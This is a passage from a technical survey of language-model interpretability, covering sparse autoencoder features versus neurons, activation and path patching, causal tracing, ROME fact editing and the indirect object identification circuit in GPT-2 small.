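A feature that is easy to describe might still come from the data or the SAE rather than from anything the transformer learned. In 2025 researchers tested this by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. An automated pipeline described the features and scored how well each description predicted when its feature was active. The scores were about as good as those for features from trained transformers.

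A random network can preserve the sparse structure of text, in which any one word is absent from most sentences. It turns the same word into the same starting vector every time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word and the pipeline can describe it perfectly. Random networks may also add sparse structure of their own. A good description score therefore doesn't show that a feature is part of anything the network has learned. Features from trained networks may still be meaningful, but distinguishing them from features of random networks takes some other test.

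One test of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features is whether they help with practical tasks, and in 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results. The team compared SAE features with a linear probe, a classifier that learns a single direction from labelled examples, on recognising harmful requests. The probe did better, especially on kinds of request missing from the training data. By December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team described a shift from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems directly.

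How well a direction detects harmful requests is only indirect evidence about circuits, because the direction might play no part in how the model responds to them. A probe has the advantage of being trained on labels for the concept, but an SAE may find features that nobody thought to label. Gorton's SAE, for example, found curve features in InceptionV1 at orientations missing from the hand-made list.

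Interventions test feature faithfulness more directly, and Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, show that a plausible feature can fail such a test. They asked an Anthropic model for the colour of grass and found two features that seemed to mean "green". The features came from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a block's output instead of rebuilding its input. Both features were active on the same word of the prompt, raised the logits of green-related words, and responded to similar passages elsewhere. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

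The second feature fed into later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The feature was real, but its description was wrong, and only an intervention exposed the error.

Goel and her colleagues then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's output on a given prompt when they inhibited it. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one, and scored the ranking from 0 if the right feature came first to 1 if it came last. With only the passages that activated each feature most, Opus scored 0.457, barely better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Adding the later features that each feature connects to improved the score to 0.381,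 and also adding the words each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the usual method of labelling features from the passages that activate them most is a poor guide to what they do.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, raises a problem for the idea that a feature is a direction. He trained a single vector which, when added to a language model's activations, steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One task was writing with negative sentiment. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards their own task but, when added together, steered towards an unrelated third. If directions were features in the simple sense, increasing a vector's strength should only strengthen the same effect, and adding two vectors should produce both effects.

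Hewitt trained these vectors to behave oddly, so ordinary features may not behave the same way, though he sees no reason to consider SAE directions more natural. He accepts that some directions may still work linearly, and his result doesn't show how often SAE features change meaning with strength. But it is a reason to be careful with experiments that turn a feature up far beyond its normal range, because the feature's label may no longer describe what the model is responding to.

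These results show that being describable, sparse and causally used are different properties, though researchers often treat them as one. A unit is describable if someone can say in advance what will activate it. A set of units is sparse if only a few of them are needed on a given input. A unit is causally used if changing it changes the output. Random networks yield sparse, describable features even though they have learned no computation, and the hex-code feature had a convincing description but no effect on the answer to the question about grass. The same distinctions matter for neurons, which researchers began to favour again in late 2026.

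### The case for going back to neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew the interpretation of the car-and-dog circuit that he had helped publish in 2020. He writes that no later part of the network uses that combination of dog neurons as a car signal. If the car feature were stored in those neurons, some later part would have to extract it. He also knows of no other published circuit that shows a feature stored this way.

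According to the journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the supposed dog neurons seem to respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, whether dogs or cars. Feature visualisation had produced dogs because the training images contain so many of them that the optimisation gets stuck on dog-like pictures. The cat-and-car neuron seems to respond to V shapes, including fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat, while round shapes lower its activation.

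Cammarata also tested what happens when a network runs short of neurons, which is when superposition should appear. He cut layer 3b of InceptionV1, where the curve detectors are, from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. He reports that the ten neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for curves and rings in general, rather than becoming mixtures of unrelated things. He also reports that features from an SAE responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

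This is good evidence against the original example, and the compression test is fair because it could easily have given the opposite result. However, the evidence comes from only one layer of one old image network.

The essay's claims about language models are broader and rest on softer evidence. Neurons in many recent language models multiply two quantities together:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g^\top x)\,(u^\top x)$$

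Here $x$ is the vector the MLP block receives, and $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's weights. SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that stays close to zero when its input is negative. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the activation can be too. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

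In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found good explanations for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or about 1.7%. The share reported since then is higher, partly because of better tools and newer models, and partly because of the way of counting. Cammarata says the share depends on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to sea voyages in general and steam engines. He calls that one job with offshoots.

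He explains such offshoots by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. The explanation is plausible, and snapshots from training can support it by showing the order in which these responses appeared. Without snapshots, it is too easy to apply, because an inventive reader could find a chain of associations between almost any two things, even Korean text and HTTP requests.

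*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises the mixed reactions to the essay reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal computation. Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, since someone can know what makes each neuron fire without knowing how thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledged that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

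### Measuring what neurons do

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. On every pass through the model, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had been 2 nats, this increase would lower the right token's probability by about 6% in relative terms.

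Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but found few modes even in those.

They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and they tested the descriptions in several ways. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado, for example, looks different from random text. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token. When the researchers ablated a neuron and substituted the simulated values, they reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. Unlike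 the detection score, this result ties the description to the neuron's causal role. It applies only where the neuron fires strongly, but the model depends most on those activations.

These results could depend on the kind of text used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the forum user testingthewaters (2026) asks whether they would hold for gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safety training, or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unfamiliar inputs like these, and a neuron with one clear function on ordinary text might respond differently to them.

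Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what each neuron adds to the residual stream, which is always its activation times one fixed vector. They translated these vectors into words with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as an average, over many positions in text, of how the model's later computation responds to small changes in an activation.

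One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why it helps to look at a neuron's output as well as its inputs. It adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Anyone looking only at what activates the neuron would probably call it polysemantic, even though its output is the same in both cases, and an automated description of its inputs doesn't mention John.

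Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure would not include a neuron that did one job in legal texts and an unrelated one in recipes. Modes, as Tigges and colleagues define them, are better suited to detecting such neurons.

They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. So, as with attention heads, a small effect from ablating one neuron is weak evidence that the neuron doesn't matter. On practical tasks, neurons had some of the same problems as SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering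 models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

### How many neurons a model needs

The 2.9% result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, counting how many of each model's strongest neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

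Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models, though only 1.4-fold in Granite.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. The study found that counting its neurons raises the share their method keeps from Goodfire's figure of about 8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai instead ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

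The study also found that expert neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models looked very selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent to them. The neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, grouped the same tokens. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens before they reach the neurons. The study does not yet include this test for the model that Goodfire used.

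Despite its title, the study tests only sparsity. It includes no descriptions of neurons, so it can't contradict the estimate that 90% of poles have one main job. It does show that a model with clean neurons would still be hard to follow, since nobody can read 286,000 neurons for every token.

Circuits for particular behaviours can be much smaller. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), from the research organisation Transluce, found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made a verb agree with its subject. On a task that requires naming the capital of the state a city is in, small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and steering them changed the answer. The paper also found that circuits built from MLP neurons were as sparse as those built from SAE features. The larger numbers come from keeping the overall loss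 low, which means preserving everything that affects the next token, while these circuits only have to account for one choice.

### Where the compression might be

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that both sides may be partly right. She expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that the stream has a greater need for compression, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, which probably isn't worth correcting. She also points to a method that splits a model's weights into separate working parts. It found fewer parts in use in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more parts than neurons if each neuron were shared among many features. Her arguments support her expectation but don't demonstrate it, though they fit the results from Goodfire and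 from Shone and Dunlap.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP block has 3,072 neurons but the residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so the stream must compress what the neurons write, and the vectors they write can't all be perpendicular. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still consider neurons polysemantic, but they describe a problem that would remain even with perfect units. All units share the same narrow stream, so two units can have a large weight between them just because their directions overlap. That weight may do nothing useful, and the two units may never be active on the same text. Even with a good description of every neuron, a researcher would still have to run the model on real inputs, and intervene, to find out which connections it uses.

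## Patching one activation, step by step

A patching experiment runs a model on two prompts that differ in one controlled way, then copies an activation from one run into the other. Many experiments use the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The clean prompt opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt, for which the right answer is "John".

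The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It should be positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one.

### Denoising and noising

To find activations that can bring back the answer "Mary", researchers put clean activations into the corrupted run. They call this denoising:

1. Write a clean and a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens, and choose a metric.
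2. Run the model on the clean prompt, save its activations and record the metric.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again. When the calculation reaches the chosen site, such as one head's output at one position, overwrite the activation there with the saved one.
5. Let the run continue, so that every later component works from the changed residual stream, and record the metric again.
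6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every site of interest, and average the results over many pairs of prompts.

Researchers usually report how much of the gap between the two original runs the patch closes:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and patching one head raises the corrupted value to 2. Then $R = (2+1)/(3+1)$, so denoising this head recovers 75% of the gap. A head that works against the right answer gives a negative score.

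Noising reverses the procedure. Researchers save the activations from the corrupted run, then run the clean prompt and overwrite one activation with its corrupted counterpart. They measure the resulting drop in the metric as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, $(m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{patched}})/(m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}})$. If noising the same head lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2, the effect is only 25%. The two percentages can differ because a component's effect may depend on the state of the rest of the model. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

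The prompts must have the same number of tokens so that a saved activation can be inserted at the matching position. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how models recover from damaged text, patched only prompts with replaced or misspelled words because deleting or adding words had changed the number of tokens.

Each patched activation needs its own run, as Nanda notes in *Attribution Patching*. Testing each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at every position of the IOI prompt, which has about 14 tokens, therefore takes roughly 2,000 runs for a single pair of prompts. Because a full sweep takes so many runs, searches in large models often begin with a faster approximation based on gradients.

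Sweeps are still normal practice. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patched 160 pairs of prompts at every position in all 36 layers of a Qwen3 model. The study used each kind of prompt as the clean one in turn, and it counted an effect as significant only if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

### What the prompts have in common

Patching can only find components that process the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". If the other prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching finds the components that process the landmark and recall its location. If the other prompt is an Italian translation of the first, patching would instead reveal where the model represents the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum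 is in the country of" can reveal what determines which fact the model recalls. None of these pairs would reveal a component that does the same thing on both prompts, even if the model could not answer without it.

For this reason, researchers often use several corruptions of the same prompt. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, started with the prompt "The number of a's in apple is" and made corrupted versions by changing the word, the letter, or both.

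The choice of words can change which components an experiment finds. Zhang and Nanda tested this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) on the IOI task, for which Kevin Wang and colleagues had already mapped a circuit in GPT-2 small. The circuit includes three name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, and S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

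When they corrupted only the second "John", every method missed at least two of the three name movers but found some of the S-inhibition heads. When they replaced the first two names with unrelated ones, most methods found all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads. The second result makes sense because "Mary" no longer appears in the corrupted prompt, so only an activation that carries the name itself can bring it back. A researcher who tried only one of these corruptions would have reported a very incomplete circuit.

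### Noise, averages or a matched prompt

There are four common ways to remove the information that the model needs:

| Method | What the researcher does | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Overwrites an activation with zeros in a normal run | Needs no second prompt | Removes everything the activation carries, and zero has no special meaning to the model |
| Mean | Overwrites it with its average over many inputs | Keeps what the inputs have in common | The average may not resemble the activation on any real input |
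| Gaussian noise | Adds random numbers to the starting vectors of key tokens, then restores clean activations | Works without a matching prompt | The model never met such inputs in training, and the noise level affects the result |
| Matched prompt | Uses activations from a real prompt that differs in one respect | Isolates that difference | Someone has to write suitable pairs |

Zhang and Nanda compared the last two methods. On the IOI prompts, the name movers normally put 58% of their attention on the right name. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" kept this pattern but reversed the roles of the two names. Adding noise to the second "John" split the attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. So the noise disrupted how the heads work as well as removing information.

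This also affected the patching results. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the logit difference after a name swap, but only 49% after noise. With noise, a first-layer head known to help with the task appeared to harm it.

In another task, the model must complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a later year. Noise and matched prompts identified mostly different heads, and only the matched-prompt list agreed well with earlier circuit studies. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend matched prompts wherever possible. They have evidence that noise pushes the model into unnatural states, but they call it tentative. Noise also doesn't always exaggerate an effect. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, for instance, matched prompts gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did.

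Later work mostly follows this advice, but noise is still used where matching inputs are hard to make. For example, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) uses noise to corrupt the input of a model that makes predictions from tables. Other data already come in pairs. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for reward models, which score how good a response is. These models are trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which researchers can use as the clean and corrupted inputs.

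### Choosing what to measure

Measuring a patch's effect by the probability of the right answer can make equal changes inside the model look very different. If a patch raises one token's logit by 2 and leaves the others alone, the token's probability can go from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 20% to 65%, depending on where it started. The logit difference changes by 2 in both cases. The logit difference also better matches how transformers work, since components add to the residual stream and the logits are almost a linear function of the result.

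Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. The IOI circuit includes two such heads. After the name swap, the average probability of "Mary" was 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than three percentage points on average. Patching one of the heads lowered it by 2.2 points, just short of Zhang and Nanda's cutoff of 2.7. Both heads were detected when they measured the logit difference instead.

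The logit difference is also useful because it doesn't change when a head raises every name's logit equally, so the experiment excludes parts of the model that only determine that the next word should be a name. But it can give a false positive, because a patch can raise the score by lowering the wrong answer's logit. In the made-up example, a patch that only made the two names equally likely would change the logit difference from −1 to 0 and appear to recover 25% of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's logit separately.

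*Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules, keeps the normalised logit difference and also records whether a patch changes the model's choice between two answers. It counts a change only if those answers together have at least 30% of the probability, which usually excludes patches that simply break the model.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's whole output with its output on the clean prompt:

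$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

Here $t$ runs over all the tokens in the vocabulary. KL divergence detects changes that the researcher didn't think to look for, but it also includes changes that have nothing to do with the task. Accuracy can miss important components, because a component can contribute a great deal without changing the top answer. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since this takes little extra work once the model has run, and relying most on the logit difference if the metrics disagree.

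None of these metrics is well suited to longer behaviours. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that changing an instruction may change the task itself, and that the score of one token is weak evidence of whether a model follows the instruction throughout its answer. Its main experiments therefore compare two models on the same input instead of one model on two inputs.

### Where to patch, and how much at once

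Researchers can patch anything from the whole residual stream at one position to a single neuron or sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large units and then moving to smaller ones. Results for large units need careful interpretation. For example, the residual stream at the last position after the last layer determines the output, so restoring it always recovers 100% of the gap. A sweep of the residual stream shows where the information is at each layer, but not which component put it there.

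Sometimes patching a single layer has almost no effect, so researchers patch a window of several neighbouring layers. This can reveal a joint effect of the layers, but the result applies only to the whole window. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying single layers first.

If a patch changes nothing, the information may still be in the patched activation, although *PatchLens* (2026) concludes in its introduction for non-experts that it lies elsewhere. As with ablation, another circuit may be doing the same job. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two further reasons: the clean activation may not fit the corrupted context, or the behaviour may depend on many activations together. The book recommends also patching unrelated states as a control and repeating the test on new kinds of prompts.

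### Tracing a fact through GPT-2 XL

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the best-known patching experiment, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a language model recalls facts. They called their version of denoising "causal tracing". They used 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, completes correctly. For example, it completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

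For each statement, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the starting vectors of the subject, here "The Space Needle". The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's ordinary token vectors, and they repeated each test with ten random samples. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored the clean residual stream at one position and layer at a time.

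Restoring the state just before the answer worked well in the last layers, which is unsurprising. But the effect also peaked much earlier, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring the state there at layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the drop caused by the noise.

To find out which components were responsible, the team restored the outputs of the MLP blocks and the attention layers separately. They restored ten layers at a time because restoring a single layer's output usually had almost no effect. At the last subject token, the peak effect was 6.6 points for MLP blocks and 1.6 for attention.

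The researchers also restored an early state while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead made much less difference. This supports the idea that MLP blocks in the middle layers are essential for processing information about the subject.

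Meng and colleagues proposed that these blocks recognise the subject at its last token and add stored facts about it to the residual stream. Attention in later layers then copies the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. Some cases didn't fit. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last token.

Zhang and Nanda repeated the MLP experiment on 145 pairs of matched facts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and found that much of the pattern depended on the method:

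- **Corruption.** With noise there was a clear peak around layer 16. With matched prompts there was hardly any, and across window sizes the peak from noise was two to five times higher.
- **Window.** Restoring five layers together gave a peak 1.75 times as high as adding up the effects of restoring each one separately.
- **Metric.** With matched prompts, the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratio fell from 1.74 to 0.77, so by logit difference the middle tokens mattered more.

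"The middle MLP layers at the last subject token" is a much less precise location than the original heatmaps suggest, especially for any one layer. Zhang and Nanda don't say the original result was an illusion, however.

### From tracing a fact to editing it

Meng and colleagues tested their account by changing facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP block as a memory that turns a key, representing the subject, into a value, representing what the model knows about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes the subject's key $k$ and searches for a value $v$ that produces the answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix:

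$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other memories small.

The edits worked best at the last subject token, and those around layer 18 carried over best to reworded prompts. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that causal tracing had found where the model stores facts. But both results were averages over many facts, so they could agree even if tracing gave no useful information about any particular fact.

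In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing effects with editing success, fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knows and edited each one at nine layers. Many facts seemed to lie outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods usually target. Yet ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most layers.

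The researchers also tested how well the choice of layer and the tracing effect predicted an edit's success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing may have added so little because nearly every edit succeeded, which left little variation to predict. But it was hardly more useful with other editing methods and goals, where success varied more. There, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

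These other goals included erasing a fact and strengthening one. Tracing was most informative when the researchers trained the model to give the right answer to the noisy prompt, which is almost the same setup as causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues still credit causal tracing with showing that the last subject token is important, and editing there does work better on average. Their explanation is that causal tracing measures where the model carries a fact during a run, while editing depends on where a change can override it. Because the residual stream gathers information over many layers, an edit in one layer may outweigh what the others add. Meng and colleagues had already suggested that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact, which would also make the best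 layer for an edit hard to predict.

### What "localised" can still mean

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the mismatch more specifically. Changing an activation along one direction can switch on a normally dormant pathway, so the output changes as if the researcher had changed the feature the model uses. The paper shows that this effect is closely connected to rank-one edits such as those made by ROME, so an edit could succeed at a place that normally has nothing to do with the fact.

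Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same weakness outside factual recall. They used a known method to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that seemed to represent truthfulness. Simple changes to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of change to random heads usually did little. But when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit to each group, random heads often did just as well. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were enough on their own. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a property such as truthfulness is localised where the edit was made, unless edits elsewhere fail under an equally thorough search.

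Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, defend localisation but not causal tracing. They argue that methods based only on the output tend to find the components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer, and that to change the fact itself, one should edit the earlier MLP layers that look it up. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they located these layers by training classifiers on the activations and checking where the sport became readable.

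They then fine-tuned different parts of three models to change the sports of selected athletes. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions. The team also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts to see whether the other half would return. Up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten information came back after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The advantage was smaller when the researchers changed every athlete in a sport at once, and the retraining test was informative for only one of their tasks. Still, these results suggest that the location of an edit matters more for its robustness than for whether it works on the original prompt.

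Work from 2026 mostly supports the finding of Hase and colleagues, though not for every model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in missing tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in another. The study therefore chose where to edit by testing edits directly. *The Anatomy of an Edit* similarly compares successful and failed edits afterward, rather than tracing the fact beforehand.

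The layer a fact is traced to can also depend on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with one prompt, and to layers 12 and 20 with two others. These are only a few examples, but they are a reason not to speak of a single layer where a model stores a fact.

"Localised" can therefore describe a site where restoring an activation brings back the answer, where the weights supply the information, or where an edit changes the answer most reliably. Activation patching tests only the first of these. *Weight Patching* notes that sites found this way may merely pass on or combine a signal from elsewhere. The result also holds only for the prompts, corruption, metric and window that the researchers used.

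## Tracing connections between components

When researchers patch a head's output, every later component receives the changed residual stream. If the answer changes, the head matters, but its effect may have reached the logits directly or through other heads. A proposed circuit includes connections as well as components, so researchers also need an experiment that changes only what one component receives from another.

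*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced an experiment called path patching and used it to trace how GPT-2 small does the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The resulting circuit is probably the most studied in any language model.

### One sender and one receiver

Path patching measures how much a sender, usually an attention head, influences the output through a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head. It can also be the final residual stream. The method takes four runs:

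1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on a new prompt and save the sender's output.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the new prompt, and freeze every other head at its output from the first run. Let the MLP blocks and normalisation steps recompute. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original prompt once more with nothing frozen. Overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded one, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

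Freezing the other heads in the third run blocks detours. Otherwise the sender could change a head in between, which would then change the receiver. Because the residual stream is a sum, the stream that the receiver reads changes from $x$ to

$$x' = x + (o_{\text{new}} - o_{\text{orig}}) + \Delta_{\text{MLP}}$$

where $o$ is the sender's output and $\Delta_{\text{MLP}}$ is the resulting change in the MLP blocks between sender and receiver.

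If the logit difference is 3.5 in the first run and 2.8 in the last, corrupting this one connection has removed a fifth of the model's preference for the right answer. When the receiver is the final residual stream, this drop measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. The effect is direct in that it passes through no other head, though it may pass through MLP blocks. The experiment is a form of noising, so it shows how much the model depends on the connection while the rest of the network works normally.

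### Testing many paths together

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. In a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add to the residual stream, the input reaches the output by four routes. The researchers give each route its own copy of the input:

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

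When all four copies are identical, this is the original network. To test whether the second layer uses the first layer's output, one changes only $x_3$. A larger hypothesis lists all the paths that are supposed to matter. Those paths get the original input, and the rest get a different one. If the hypothesis is right, the output should hardly change.

The team tried this on induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model, using ordinary web text. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 0% means it does no better than assuming that the induction heads do nothing, and 100% means it reproduces the model's loss on every token. The standard account, in which the keys depend on a previous-token head while the queries and values come directly from the tokens, scored only 28.2%.

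Adding paths through early heads that attend to their own position raised the score to 48.6%. Allowing matches on several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. One of the heads also copied words that tend to recur, regardless of what came before them, and including the paths for this raised the score to 73.5%. The standard account describes a real mechanism but leaves out much of what these heads do on ordinary text.

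A high score shows that the listed paths are sufficient, but the list may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among identical voters. Any majority determines the result, so a hypothesis that includes only those voters gets a perfect score even though it omits the others. Wang and colleagues had already found a similar problem in GPT-2 small.

### Working back from the answer

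Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. To make the prompts they patched from, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". These ABC prompts keep the grammar, so the next word should still be a name, but no name is repeated and there is no single right answer. Patching from them therefore removes the information the task depends on.

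The researchers started at the output, taking each head at the final "to" as the sender and the final residual stream as the receiver. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching three of them sharply lowered the logit difference, and on average these heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary". To check whether these heads, which they called name movers, copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the residual stream at a name's position by each head's output-value matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

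The researchers next asked why the name mover heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". The key at "Mary" can't contain the answer, because it depends only on text before the second "John". The team therefore used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four heads that influence those queries. When the researchers patched all four connections at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The four heads put about half of their attention on the second "John". They are called S-inhibition heads because they steer the name movers' attention away from the subject of the sentence.

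These heads could be passing on the name to avoid or the position to avoid. To separate the two, the team patched in their outputs from specially altered prompts. Swapping the first two names reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name the same. Other changes make the name signal random or reverse it. The resulting logit difference was roughly

$$2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

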